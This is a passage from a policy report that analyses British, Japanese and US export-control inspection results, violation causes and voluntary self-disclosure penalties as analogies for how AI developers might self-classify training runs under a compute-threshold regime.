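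The third grade covers both sloppy filing and a real error in a single shipment. Adding up the two lower grades would therefore overcount wrongful inclusions, while counting only the lowest would miss some.

The lowest grade has a similar problem. In 2025, the reasons for it fell into five groups:

- no valid undertaking (a written commitment from the recipient of the goods)
- no valid approval from the Ministry of Defence
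- a destination that the licence did not permit
- goods that the licence did not permit
- no valid export licence

The last three reasons are the closest to wrongful inclusion as it would occur in AI training. In the first two, the exporter broke a condition of the licence but did not necessarily misjudge what it was sending. The goods and destination might have been acceptable if it had obtained the right document first. The annual report gives no count for each reason, so it is unclear how many of the 64 non-compliant results in 2025 involved a misclassified item.

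### British results from 2023 to 2025

ECJU made 383 checks in 2025, up from 270 in 2024. The results by type of check were as follows.

| Check | Year | Compliant | Generally compliant | Not fully compliant | Non-compliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-time | 2023 | 17 | 16 | 7 | 7 (15%) | 47 |
| First-time | 2024 | 15 | 13 | 12 | 11 (22%) | 51 |
| First-time | 2025 | 26 | 17 | 16 | 19 (24%) | 78 |
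| Routine | 2023 | 53 | 48 | 25 | 35 (22%) | 161 |
| Routine | 2024 | 52 | 34 | 47 | 33 (20%) | 166 |
| Routine | 2025 | 82 | 60 | 42 | 40 (18%) | 224 |
| Revisit | 2023 | 27 | 6 | 2 | 1 (3%) | 36 |
| Revisit | 2024 | 29 | 5 | 5 | 5 (11%) | 44 |
| Revisit | 2025 | 38 | 9 | 8 | 5 (8%) | 60 |

The totals for 2025 add up to 362, and the UK Government does not explain the other 21 checks. The gap for 2024 is nine checks.

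At first-time checks in 2025, 19 of 78 firms (24%) were non-compliant and 26 (33%) were fully compliant. With so few firms, the percentage could easily have come out differently by chance. One standard way to express this is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (19/78), n is the number of checks (78), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, which runs from about 16% to about 35%. This range applies to new licence holders in general only if the 78 firms resembled a random sample of them, and there is no reason to assume they did.

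The apparent worsening since 2023 is weak evidence for the same reason. If nothing had changed, a gap at least as large as the one between 7 of 47 and 19 of 78 would still appear about one time in five. ECJU may also have changed how it picks new firms. Since June 2024, it has contacted some new licence holders (36 in 2024 and 33 in 2025) to assess what they know and whether they need an inspection. If inspectors then visit the firms that seemed least sure of the rules, first-time results will look worse even if new licence holders are no worse than before.

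In routine checks, the share of non-compliant firms stayed between 18% and 22% from 2021 to 2025, although the number of checks fell by more than half and then partly recovered. The fully compliant share fell from 48% in 2021 to 31% in 2024, then rose to 37% in 2025. Firms may have become worse at paperwork, or newly trained inspectors may have been stricter about small errors. Either would explain why full compliance became rarer while serious failures did not become more common.

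Results look better on revisits, where 5 of 60 firms (8%) were non-compliant in 2025. All of these 60 firms had failed before, so most firms seem to correct the problems an inspector points out. But they know what the inspector will look for and roughly when, so a revisit is a poor test of how they would behave unobserved.

In their 2022 review of the system, the Committees on Arms Export Controls questioned whether the visits worked, because 14% of revisited firms had still been non-compliant in 2019, up from 9% in 2018. The published data name no companies, so outsiders cannot see whether the same firms keep failing. The government replied that non-compliance usually came from poor understanding or incomplete records rather than illicit behaviour. That is plausible, but the annual reports contain no figures on intent to support it.

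Witnesses also told the MPs that the unit was short of technical knowledge. A trade union representative said that technical officers were accompanying inspectors less often than before. Such a shortage particularly affects checks on self-classification. An inspector without technical training can see from an invoice that goods went to a country the licence does not cover, but may not notice that a firm has misread a pump's specifications. An AI auditor who accepted the developer's compute figure and checked only that the forms were complete would miss most of the errors described in the previous section.

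The consequences for firms were mostly mild. ECJU sent 66 warning letters in 2025 and suspended the licences of two repeat offenders. It also advised firms to give up open licences that did not cover their goods, to prevent accidental misuse. An AI authority could likewise advise developers to give up registrations for classes they have no chance of fitting.

### What Japanese inspectors found

METI's inspections mainly test the firm's compliance programme. The firm first submits a checklist about its own controls, and inspectors then go through it item by item, asking questions and looking at supporting documents. The written outcome is either no findings, a request for corrections, or a serious finding. A request for corrections means the firm follows its programme but does some of it inadequately. A serious finding means the firm has broken the law, made a false statement, or entirely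 failed to follow some part of the programme.

In fiscal 2024, METI carried out 86 of these inspections, 82 of them at firms with registered programmes. It had no findings at 19 firms (22%), requested corrections from 58 (67%) and made serious findings at 9 (11%). Most of these firms had already written down their procedures and filed them with the government, so the results are weak evidence about exporters that have no procedures.

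Japanese and British audits emphasise different things, so Japan's 22% and the 33% or 37% of British firms that were fully compliant do not show that British firms do better. A Japanese firm can receive a request for corrections because it has not trained its directors, even if every shipment was lawful. A British inspector is more concerned with whether the exports met the terms of the licence.

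The inspectors recorded 218 written findings, often several at one firm, and only 24 of them concerned classification itself. The review of transactions, which includes classification, accounted for 103, and the use of bulk licences for another 22. Some firms had reused a supplier's classification certificate without asking what it was based on. One firm skipped its review of repeat orders even when it shipped under a bulk licence, although each shipment needed a fresh decision. METI's *外為法法令遵守立入検査の結果について（安全保障貿易管理関係）（2023年度）* (2024) criticizes the use of classification forms with the answer already filled in. A developer could easily do the same by copying last month's record for this month's training run.

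Results have varied considerably from year to year. In fiscal 2022, METI had no findings at 25 of the 54 firms it inspected (46%) and made a serious finding at only one. In fiscal 2023, it had no findings at 21 of 100 firms and made serious findings at 13. Japanese exporters are unlikely to have deteriorated that fast. A different mix of firms or stricter inspectors could account for much of the change, but the published figures don't show which. For fiscal 2021, METI's *外為法法令遵守立入検査結果について（安全保障貿易関係）【２０２１年度】* (2022) records only 75 of 90 inspections at firms with registered programmes, so the mix does change.

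METI believes that inspections improve behaviour. In fiscal 2024, it had findings at 7 of the 8 firms it inspected for the first time (88%) and at 60 of the 78 it had inspected before (77%). With only eight firms in the first group, that difference is almost no evidence of an effect. The previous year's comparison is stronger because it includes more first-time firms, with findings at 25 of 27 (93%), compared with 54 of 73 others (74%). I still expect some of that gap comes from age and experience, since a firm on its third inspection has usually been exporting for longer.

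### Why Japanese exporters broke the rules

METI separately analyses the violations it handles each year, whether or not an inspection was involved. METI's *外為法違反事案の分析結果について（安全保障貿易関係）（2024年度）* (2025) assigns each case one main cause. Comparable breakdowns for earlier years appear in METI's *外為法違反事案分析（2021年度）* (2022), *外為法違反事案の分析結果について（安全保障貿易管理関係）（2022年度）* (2024) and *外為法違反事案の分析結果について（安全保障貿易関係）（2023年度）* (2024). The years in the titles are when METI decided the cases, and the violations may be older.

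| Main cause (share of cases) | FY2021 | FY2022 | FY2023 | FY2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, all causes | 51% | 64% | 70% | 52% |
| – never classified, or assumed uncontrolled | 33% | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| – relied on another firm's wrong classification | 7% | 16% | 18% | 5% |
| – misjudged the item or misread the law | 11% | 16% | 30% | 15% |
| Weak or missing management system | 29% | 28% | 21% | 36% |
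| Misapplied exemption or licence | 5% | 2% | 3% | 10% |
| Shipping or declaration error | 4% | 4% | 3% | 0% |
| Intent | 11% | 2% | 3% | 2% |

Classification was the largest cause in all four years. In fiscal 2024, it accounted for 52% of cases. In most of those (32% of all cases), the exporter had never classified the item or had assumed that no control applied, rather than misreading a difficult rule. Misapplied exemptions accounted for another 9%, and misapplied licences for 1%. If developers behaved similarly, an authority might prevent more errors by making sure everyone did the calculation than by refining the formula.

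The smaller percentages are less reliable because they may represent only a few cases. METI does not publish the number of cases, but the fiscal 2023 percentages fit a total of 33 and the fiscal 2024 percentages fit a total of about 80. Larger totals could give the same percentages, so these are only inferences. If these totals are right, the share of firms that relied on someone else's wrong classification fell from 18% to 5% because the number of such cases went from six to four while the total grew.

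METI's examples closely resemble errors a developer might make. One exporter replaced a discontinued product with a substitute of similar performance and assumed the substitute was also uncontrolled. Another checked its product against one entry on the control list when two were relevant, much as a developer might check a training run's size but forget to check its purpose. A third kept exporting a product after a change in the law made it a controlled item.

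Two of the examples concern exemptions. Japan exempts some exports below a value limit, which applies to the whole contract, but one firm split a contract that exceeded the limit into smaller shipments. A developer that divided one large training run into smaller ones would be doing much the same. Another firm used an exemption for goods returned after repair, but the exemption no longer applied because the repair had improved the product's performance. Fine-tuning could similarly take a model out of its class. METI repeats many of these examples from year to year, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

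American universities have reported similar problems. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Trends in Voluntary Self-Disclosures Related to Academia* (2024), from the US export-control agency, reviews ten years of disclosures. At least a dozen involved unauthorized exports of chemicals, microorganisms or toxins, often because of confusion over how to classify them. Two involved an exception for temporary exports, which generally requires the item to be returned within a year. Some universities kept equipment abroad longer than that without applying for an extension, which made a lawful export unlawful. These counts cover only what universities chose to report and don't show how many exports went ahead without problems.

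Only 2% of the Japanese cases in fiscal 2024 were intentional, compared with 11% in fiscal 2021. These figures probably understate the share of deliberate violations, because people who break the law on purpose usually try to hide it. METI's figures support the view that honest error and carelessness are common, but they cannot show that deliberate misuse is rare.

### How the violations came to light

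The same analyses record how each case surfaced. They count as voluntary notification both cases the firm found itself and cases another company pointed out to it.

| How the case surfaced (share of cases) | FY2021 | FY2022 | FY2023 | FY2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary notification | 66% | 48% | 48% | 37% |
| Customs | 20% | 36% | 43% | 59% |
| METI | 14% | 16% | 9% | 4% |
| Voluntary share, firms with registered programmes | 90% | 67% | 73% | 70% |
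| Voluntary share, other firms | 53% | 40% | 36% | 24% |

Inferred totals suggest that Japanese firms have not become much less willing to report themselves, even though the voluntary share of cases fell. On those totals, voluntary notifications rose from about 16 in fiscal 2023 to about 30 in fiscal 2024, while customs cases rose from about 14 to about 47. The share fell because customs officers found many more violations, mostly at firms without registered programmes.

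Customs officers found these cases largely by examining exports after the goods had left. They can do this because almost every physical export produces a customs declaration, whether or not the exporter thought it needed a licence. METI itself found only 4% of cases. For AI training, the nearest thing to a customs declaration would be a data centre's own record of who used which chips and for how long. Without such a record, an authority would depend on inspections and on developers' honesty. In Japan, inspections and exporters' own disclosures together uncovered well under half of the cases.

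In fiscal 2024, 70% of cases at firms with registered programmes came from voluntary notification, against 24% at other firms. METI takes this as evidence of the value of internal audits, and firms with programmes did find 61% of their cases themselves, compared with 17% elsewhere. This is plausible because a firm that never audits itself has nothing to report. But firms that register a programme may already be more cautious, and they have a bulk licence to protect. The comparison also covers only violations that came to light, so it leaves out any that a registered firm concealed and customs never found.

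Registered firms accounted for 29% of known violations in fiscal 2024. METI does not say how many controlled shipments each group made, so this figure does not show that registered firms break the rules less often. A large manufacturer with a good programme could have more violations than a small trader because it exports far more.

### From failed inspections to an error rate

It is tempting to take the British figure of 24% and say that about a quarter of self-classified training runs would be wrong. The figure counts firms, however, and an inspector may look at many shipments before grading one. Suppose that a single serious error is enough for a firm to fail, and that errors occur independently. Then the share of firms that fail is:

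F = 1 − (1 − e)ᵏ

F is the failure rate, e is the chance of a serious error in any one shipment, and k is the number of shipments the inspector examines. The answer depends heavily on k, which ECJU does not publish.

| Shipments examined per firm | Error rate per shipment that would give 24% failures |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5.4% |
| 20 | 1.4% |
| 100 | 0.3% |

Errors are unlikely to be independent, because a firm that misreads a licence will probably repeat the mistake each time it uses that licence. In the extreme case, 24% of firms would get every shipment wrong and the rest would get none wrong. The error rate per shipment could then also be 24%, if all firms shipped equally often. The inspection results are compatible with anything between this case and fully independent errors.

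Targeting raises the failure rate, because inspectors who concentrate on risky firms will find more failures than a random selection would. But inspections can also miss failures. Inspectors work from records the firm has kept and may not catch technical errors. They also visit only firms that hold a licence, so an exporter that wrongly decides its product needs no licence, and never registers for one, would not normally be inspected. Border seizures show that such gaps matter. HMRC, the British tax and customs authority, recorded 172 seizures of strategic goods in 2025 that breached licensing rules or embargoes, though it does not say how many belonged to licence holders.

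The companies that audits miss could matter even more for AI. If small training runs need no registration, as in MIRI's draft treaty, an authority that audited only registered developers would never check a company that had underestimated its compute and filed nothing.

These data contain almost nothing on wrongful exclusion. Inspectors look for exports that lacked a proper licence, and the data include no count of the sales that cautious firms abandoned or the licences they obtained unnecessarily. METI mentions one exporter that shipped goods under its bulk licence, although they qualified for the low-value exemption, to avoid having to decide whether the exemption applied. The export was harmless, but the firm had made an incorrect customs declaration.

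To measure the error rate properly, researchers would have to draw a random sample of exports, including those the exporter had judged to be uncontrolled. Technical experts would classify each one without seeing the exporter's answer, and the researchers could then count errors in both directions. A limited search in Korean found no such study of export classification, though one may exist elsewhere. Tax authorities do carry out random audits, and an authority for AI training could plan for them from the start. It could select some runs at random for a full recalculation, alongside the ones it already suspected, and draw part of that random sample from data-centre records instead of its own register.

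## How voluntary self-disclosure works and what it does to the penalty

Audits and customs checks find only some of the violations that self-classification produces. Authorities learn of many others through voluntary self-disclosure, in which a party reports its own possible violation before the authority has learned of it from another source. The US export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), publishes unusually explicit terms for such reports, which it last revised in September 2024 in *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024). No AI training regime has anything similar, so the parallels with training runs are projections.

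### From first notice to full account

An exporter that finds it has shipped a pump under the wrong classification for two years should notify BIS's Office of Export Enforcement (OEE) as soon as possible. A short email is enough if it gives the company's name, a contact person and the general nature and extent of the suspected violations. If a shipment has just left and someone could still stop it, the company should contact OEE at once and put the notice in writing later.

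The company then reviews its other exports. OEE recommends going back five years, because an undisclosed violation earns no credit if investigators find it later. The full account is due within 180 days after OEE receives the first notice. It covers how and when the violations happened, who took part, what the goods were worth and what the company has done to prevent a repeat. The company attaches the licences, invoices and correspondence, and certifies that the account is true to the best of its knowledge.

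If the company meets the deadline, everything in the full account counts as disclosed on the day of the first notice, including violations it found only during the review. The company therefore has much less reason to delay the notice until the facts are clear. Missing the deadline is not a separate violation, but it can reduce or eliminate the company's credit for disclosing. OEE can grant more time, sometimes on condition that the company agrees to pause the limitation period within which the government must bring a case.

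After investigating, OEE may close the case, send a warning letter, propose charges and try to settle, or file charges if there is no settlement. It may also refer the case to the Justice Department for prosecution.

Companies can report minor or technical violations through a shorter process. The company sends an abbreviated report, which may be a spreadsheet, and can combine a quarter's violations in it. OEE generally replies within 60 days, either with a warning letter or to say that it will take no action. BIS's examples of minor violations include using the wrong licence exception when another was available. An AI developer that registered a lawful run under the wrong class would be in much the same position.

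A violation is minor only if it involves no aggravating factor, such as recklessness or concealment, so the company has to classify its violation as well as its goods. If the company is unsure, it should use the longer route. OEE can also demand a full account if it suspects that a short report hides something worse.

The radiology company that trained past its limit could follow the same steps: notify the authority when an engineer noticed the excess, recalculate its other runs, and explain the error in full later. But 180 days is a long time if the model might be dangerous, since someone could copy or release it in the meantime. An AI authority would probably want the company to state in its first notice where every copy of the model is and who can use it.

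### When a report counts as voluntary

BIS gives credit for a disclosure only if OEE receives it before OEE or any other US agency has both learned substantially the same information from another source and begun an investigation or inquiry. A company can therefore still get credit if a competitor has sent in a tip that no agency has followed up, but not once an agency has begun an inquiry, even if the company doesn't know about it.

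A company can't be sure in advance that its report will count, so it has a reason to report quickly. The same test could work badly for AI training under close monitoring. If data centres reported chip use automatically and every unusual total started an inquiry, few developers could report an excess before the authority was looking into it. The authority might have to allow a grace period of a few days to keep disclosure worthwhile.

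Disclosure also affects what a company may do with the exported item. US rules prohibit anyone who knows that a violation has occurred from certain further dealings with the item, such as reselling or servicing it. A company that has disclosed a violation can hardly claim not to know about it, but it may ask BIS for permission to continue. The 2024 revision extended this option to other people, such as a customer who holds the item. Bringing the item back to the United States requires only a notice. Permission covers future dealings and does not excuse the original export.

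An AI regime would need to decide whether a developer that discloses an unlawful training run may use the resulting model, train it further or even keep it. There is no obvious equivalent to returning an item, because copies of the model may remain elsewhere. Deleting the model might remove the danger but would also destroy evidence. Locking it away until the authority decides seems the better default, at least for a model near the limit.

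### British and Japanese procedures

British exporters disclose to HMRC, which is separate from the unit that inspects licence holders. According to the UK Government, HMRC may respond with an educational visit, a written warning or a compound settlement, a payment in place of referral to prosecutors. Cases are referred if the exporter rejects a settlement offer, and the most serious cases go directly to prosecutors. HMRC's published description of these responses includes no fixed penalty reduction for disclosure.

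Japan's METI also accepts voluntary notifications, but it has no known equivalent of the American penalty table, so the disclosure discount can be estimated only for the US system, and only roughly.

### The four base penalties

BIS does not fine every violation. It acknowledges in its guidelines that many result from carelessness or a good-faith misreading of the rules. Without aggravating factors, such violations often end with no action or a warning letter. For somewhat more serious cases, OEE can impose a suspended denial order, a ban on exporting that takes effect only if the company fails to meet conditions such as training its staff.

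If OEE chooses to impose a fine, its director decides whether the case is "egregious", meaning a particularly serious violation that calls for a strong response. The director mainly considers whether the company acted wilfully or recklessly, what its managers knew, and how much harm the export did or could have done. The base penalty depends on that decision and on whether the company disclosed the violation.

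For egregious cases, the base penalty is tied to the maximum fine the law allows for each violation:

M = the greater of $364,992 and 2 × V

M is the statutory maximum and V is the value of the transaction. The dollar amount is the 2024 figure and rises with inflation. For a single violation involving a $10 million transaction, M is $20 million, and the base penalties are as follows.

| | Disclosed voluntarily | Not disclosed voluntarily |
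|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | Up to V/2 = $5 million | Up to V = $10 million |
| Egregious | Up to M/2 = $10 million | Up to M = $20 million |

Disclosure halves the maximum penalty for both ordinary and egregious violations. For large transactions, an egregious violation that the company reports has the same maximum as an ordinary one that BIS finds by other means. For small transactions, the egregious label matters more than disclosure. On a $100,000 sale, the maximum for an ordinary violation is $50,000 with disclosure and $100,000 without, while the maximum for an egregious violation is $182,496 with disclosure and $364,992 without.

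These figures cap the starting amount, so a disclosing company may pay much less than half the value of its sale. OEE then adjusts the base penalty. Mitigating factors include prompt correction, exceptional cooperation and the likelihood that BIS would have granted a licence. Aggravating factors can raise the fine above the base penalty, but not above the statutory maximum.

The 2024 revision removed the percentages that BIS had attached to some mitigating factors, such as up to 25% for a first offence. BIS explained that companies had misread these as reductions they were entitled to. The change gives OEE more freedom to fit a penalty to the facts, but makes the penalty harder to predict for a company deciding whether to report.

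The larger change was to the caps on base penalties. Until September 2024, the base penalty for a non-egregious violation could not exceed $125,000 with disclosure or $250,000 without it. BIS noted that the $125,000 cap would have applied even to a disclosed violation worth $100 million, and it considered that amount too low to deter anyone or encourage spending on compliance.

For the $10 million transaction, removing the caps raised the penalty ceiling for a disclosed violation fortyfold, from $125,000 to $5 million. The maximum reduction for disclosure rose by the same factor. The reform therefore increased the reward for disclosing among companies that expected BIS to catch them, but it raised the possible cost of disclosing for companies that expected to escape notice. Which effect is stronger depends on the chance of detection.

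Under the guidelines, OEE treats misclassification with some leniency. An exporter that misclassifies an item may commit three violations in one shipment: the unlicensed export and two false statements in the export filing. OEE generally does not charge several violations on a single export. It also considers whether one inadvertent error caused many violations over time. A developer might make a similar error by using one wrong utilization figure in its estimates for ten training runs. Penalizing each run would make the total penalty ten times as large as penalizing the mistake once, although each of the ten models might also pose a separate risk.

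### Deciding not to disclose

Since 2023, BIS has treated a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor, and the 2024 rule made this part of the regulations. Previously, a company that found a violation and didn't disclose it lost its discount but faced no extra penalty. Now OEE may also increase the fine, or bring charges where it might otherwise have sent a warning letter. In the $10 million example, a company that hid an ordinary violation could pay more than the $10 million ceiling for the base penalty, up to the statutory maximum of $20 million.

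BIS justifies the change partly on the grounds that the government may be able to limit the damage from an export in ways that the company cannot, but only if it knows about the export. The argument applies even more strongly to AI models, because an authority that learned early of an unlawful training run might still prevent the model's release.

The factor applies only when a company has identified a significant violation and chosen not to report it, so it does not reach a company that never checks its past exports. This could discourage internal audits, since an audit might create something close to a duty to report. BIS partly offsets that by treating a failure to take minimal care as recklessness and by considering whether managers should have known about the violation. It also looks favourably on a compliance programme that uncovers a problem and leads to disclosure.

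An apparent drafting error in the BIS guidelines makes the effect of failing to disclose less clear. The guidelines give substantial weight to "Factor D" when deciding whether a case is egregious, and describe it there as the company's individual characteristics. But in the revised list of factors, D is the failure to disclose and individual characteristics are E. BIS probably forgot to update the letter. If someone followed the letter rather than the description, failing to disclose could help move a case into the egregious row and double its penalty ceiling.

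### American enforcement since 2024

The 2024 matrix has no known replacement, although enforcement has become harsher. In March 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised a "dramatic" increase in enforcement, including larger fines, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *U.S. Government Signals Intent to Increase Enforcement of U.S. Export Controls* (2025). David Peters, who leads export enforcement at BIS, told Congress in February 2026 that the available fines were too low to deter violators. By then the fixed amount in the statutory maximum had risen to about $374,000, according to SME Times.

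*Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (Office of Congressman Keith Self, 2025) describes a bill that would raise the statutory maximum to $1.2 million or four times the transaction value. If Congress passed it and BIS kept the present matrix, the ceilings for egregious cases on a $10 million transaction would double to $20 million with disclosure and $40 million without. The two non-egregious ceilings would stay the same because they depend only on the transaction value. Senators Kennedy and Kim have introduced a bill of the same name. In September 2026, *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, described legislation to raise fines as still pending. CSIS also reported that government training and outreach had slowed, which could make companies more likely to commit errors that now bring higher penalties.

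### Avoiding prosecution

A company that discloses to BIS may still worry about a criminal case, since the BIS guidelines cover only civil penalties. US export law reserves criminal punishment for wilful violations, but a company often does not know at first whether an employee acted on purpose.

The Justice Department (DOJ) adopted a single disclosure policy for corporate crime on 10 March 2026 and confirmed on 30 March that it covered export controls, according to Mondaq's *DOJ’s National Security Division Announces First Declination*. DOJ will decline to prosecute a company that voluntarily discloses a violation, cooperates fully and promptly corrects the problem, provided there are no aggravating circumstances. The company must still give up its profits from the violation. The law firm Steptoe notes that the earlier policy for national security cases offered such companies only a presumption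 of a non-prosecution agreement, in which the government agrees not to bring charges if the company meets certain conditions.

If a company narrowly misses a declination, DOJ will generally offer it a non-prosecution agreement that lasts less than three years and requires no outside monitor, according to Morrison Foerster's *DOJ National Security Division Issues First “Near-Miss” Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2026). The company's fine will be 50% to 75% below the low end of the federal sentencing guidelines range.

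Extreme Networks, a maker of networking equipment, was the first company to use this route. Employees in Russia had hidden that its products were going to a weapons manufacturer. A whistleblower alerted the company in April 2022, and it investigated. In October, during a second investigation, a journalist contacted the company with more information. The company disclosed the violations to DOJ days before the journalist's article appeared.

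DOJ decided that Extreme Networks had disclosed too late for a declination because it had acted in anticipation of press coverage. In October 2026, the company agreed to pay about $976,000 in criminal fines and forfeiture and about $1.53 million to the Treasury, a total of more than five times the sales revenue involved. The agreement ran for the full three years, slightly longer than the policy generally provides.

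The BIS test depends on what the government knows and whether it has begun an inquiry, so a disclosure made just before a news story could in principle still earn credit under it. A company that waits to finish its own investigation can therefore lose credit under one policy but keep it under the other. An AI authority could avoid this confusion by having the regulator and the prosecutor apply the same test.

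### How many companies disclose, and what happens to them

Britain publishes the clearest figures. The UK Government reports these numbers for disclosures to HMRC:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosures received | 260 | 310 | 267 |
| Letters closing the case without action | 105 | 68 | 95 |
| Warning letters | 216 | 167 | 212 |
| Settlement offers | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| Total value of offers | £2.28 million | £5.07 million | £4.29 million |

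HMRC recorded 311 outcomes in 2025, more than the 267 disclosures it received that year. It probably closed cases left over from 2024, when it received 310 disclosures and recorded only 249 outcomes, so dividing one year's outcomes by the same year's disclosures would be misleading. Over the three years, 27 of the 890 recorded outcomes (3%) were settlement offers and about two-thirds were warning letters.

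HMRC closed the other 30% without action because it found no offence, lacked evidence or did not hold the exporter responsible. Some of these exporters may have reported lawful conduct, much as a developer might apply for a licence it doesn't need, but the figures do not show how many.

The only settlements HMRC reported in 2025 were four offers averaging about £1.07 million, all made to companies that had reported themselves. By comparison, the only export-control conviction recorded between 2023 and 2025 led to a penalty of £80,000 for EDM Limited, which had exported military training equipment to Qatar. A company that looked only at these sums would see little reward for disclosure. But prosecution is not necessarily cheaper, because the exports may have differed greatly in value and a convicted company can lose future business.

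American figures are older and less complete. BIS's *Voluntary Self-Disclosure* records that 52% of the disclosures received and resolved in fiscal 2006 ended in a finding of no violation, 48% in a warning letter, and none in a fine. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, BIS has since stressed that nearly all past disclosures ended with a warning letter or no action. No official count for 2025 comparable to Britain's is known, so the current share that ends in a fine is uncertain.

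BIS created separate tracks for minor and serious disclosures in June 2022. By April 2023, it had seen no material change in the total number of disclosures, according to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter, a trade newsletter. BIS has also reported an increase in serious disclosures. Both can be true if serious cases are a small part of the total. Suppose BIS receives 400 disclosures a year, of which 40 are serious. A 50% rise in serious cases would add only 20, and a fall of 20 among the other 360 would offset it. Companies could cause such a fall without concealing anything if they combined minor violations in quarterly reports.

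The increase in serious disclosures may reflect more violations rather than more honesty, because in 2022 the United States introduced broad new controls on exports to Russia and on advanced chips for China, which gave companies more rules to break. To separate the two effects, BIS would have to know how many serious violations occurred, including those nobody reported.

### Settlements with and without disclosure

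The Bosch case shows how the matrix can work after a company misreads the rules. Bosch, the German engineering company, sold sensors and car software to China's Huawei and its affiliates between 2020 and 2024. The items were made abroad, but the Foreign Direct Product Rule extends US controls to some foreign products made with American technology. Bosch's compliance staff wrongly concluded that the rule did not cover software, only physical goods, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. Other companies had warned Bosch that the rule might apply to its products.

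Bosch disclosed the violations, and its penalty was $36,184,680 on exports that BIS valued at about $72.4 million. The penalty is almost exactly half the value of the exports, which is the maximum for a disclosed violation that is not egregious. LexBlog (2026) infers that BIS placed the case in that category. If so, BIS did not consider the case egregious even though Bosch repeatedly missed warnings, but Bosch's disclosure did not bring the penalty below that maximum.

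DOJ declined to prosecute Bosch in June 2026, its first such decision in an export-control case under its new policy. Bosch agreed to give up $11.4 million in profits, but DOJ and BIS coordinated their demands, so Bosch would pay about $3.6 million of that sum and BIS would suspend the same amount of its fine (BIS, 2026). The total still came to about $36 million, roughly three times Bosch's profit from the sales.

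Exyte, which builds semiconductor factories, also misunderstood when it needed a licence. Its Chinese subsidiary arranged for local suppliers to deliver equipment worth $2.85 million to the chipmaker SMIC. The subsidiary allegedly knew who the customer was but did not realise that US licence rules covered transfers within China. Exyte disclosed the transfers and paid a $1.5 million fine in 2026. The statutory maximum was $5.7 million, according to Mondaq's *Department Of Commerce Imposes Administrative Penalty On German Company*. The ordinary ceiling, half the transaction value, would have been $1.425 million, so BIS either considered the case egregious or let aggravating factors raise the fine slightly above that ceiling.

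The case of Teledyne FLIR, a thermal camera maker, involved both miscalculation and alleged manipulation. Under the "de minimis" rule, a foreign-made product is exempt from some US controls if controlled American parts account for a small enough share of its value. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Fines Teledyne FLIR $1 Million For Unlicensed China-Related Thermal Camera Exports* (2026) describes nine exports from Sweden to China that resulted partly from incorrect calculations of that share. BIS also alleged that, in a project with a Chinese drone maker, the company had priced a camera artificially low to keep the American share below the limit.

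The de minimis calculation resembles a compute threshold because the company itself works out whether it is below a legal limit. Choosing an artificial price is like choosing the compute formula that gives the lower total. Teledyne FLIR paid $1 million to settle 19 alleged violations it had disclosed. Some were unrelated to this calculation, so we can't tell from the settlement how much of the payment was for the miscalculation.

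Two other disclosed cases had very different penalties. Troutman Pepper Locke reports that GlobalFoundries, a chipmaker, paid $500,000 in an October 2024 case for shipments worth $17.1 million to a restricted Chinese company. Integra Technologies paid $3.3 million that December for shipments worth $6.67 million to Russian customers. The type of product and customer is not enough to tell whether either company had misread a licence requirement.

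The best-known case without disclosure credit is that of the hard drive maker Seagate. *What BIS Enforcement Shows About the VSD Decision*, an unsigned online guide, puts Seagate's 2023 penalty at $300 million for 429 violations involving about $1.1 billion of goods. It says Seagate kept shipping after a supplier had warned it in writing. The guide is a weak source, so the percentage below is approximate.

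| Case | Disclosed? | Transaction value | Penalty | Penalty as share of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bosch (2026) | Yes | $72.4 million | $36.2 million | 50% |
| Exyte (2026) | Yes | $2.85 million | $1.5 million | 53% |
| Integra (2024) | Yes | $6.67 million | $3.3 million | 49% |
| GlobalFoundries (2024) | Yes | $17.1 million | $0.5 million | 3% |
| Seagate (2023) | No | About $1.1 billion | $300 million | About 27% |

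On these figures, Seagate paid a smaller share than three of the four companies that disclosed. But the old caps still applied in 2023, and at $250,000 per violation they would have limited the fine for 429 ordinary violations to about $107 million. The $300 million fine therefore suggests that BIS considered the case egregious. The legal maximum was twice the transaction value, or about $2.2 billion, so even this record fine was a small fraction of it. BIS may have seen little point in demanding more from a single company.

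A second case without voluntary disclosure gives the opposite impression. According to SME Times, Peters testified about a penalty at the statutory maximum, the second largest of its kind that BIS had imposed. This appears to be the 2026 settlement with Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories. For large transactions, the statutory maximum is twice the value of the goods. The four disclosing companies in the table together paid about 42% of the value of their exports. Disclosure seems to have raised their penalties by about half when they are compared with Seagate, but to have cut them by nearly four-fifths when they are compared with a company that paid 200%.

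Neither comparison measures the disclosure discount. The cases differ in size, customer and degree of fault, and they fall under different versions of the guidelines. Companies that report themselves may also be more careful in general. An estimate would require many pairs of similar violations, with only one disclosed in each pair, and BIS has not published enough cases for that.

### The argument over whether to disclose

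Lawyers who advise exporters often hesitate to recommend disclosure. NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a legal blog, says the decision depends on the facts of each case. Troutman Pepper Locke, a law firm, uses the Exyte case as a warning. The equipment was in the least sensitive category of controlled goods, distributors had made the transfers, and Exyte had reported itself, yet BIS fined it more than half the value of the equipment transferred. The firm adds that BIS has lost nearly all its most experienced senior staff over the past year, which makes future decisions harder to predict.

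Disclosure has other drawbacks. The company starts a review that may cover five years of exports and gives the government documents about its customers and employees. The Bosch and Extreme Networks agreements did not protect individuals from prosecution, so managers deciding whether to disclose may have to weigh their own legal risk. An executive at an AI company could face the same conflict under a law with prison terms for training violations.

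The agencies reply that silence is riskier than it appears and that they reward honesty. Peters presented Bosch as an example of the benefits of disclosure, and John Eisenberg, head of DOJ's National Security Division, said the outcome reflected "clear benefits" for companies that report promptly, according to National Law Review's *Bosch Becomes First Company to Receive DOJ Declination*. BIS can also point out that the large majority of disclosures have ended without a fine.

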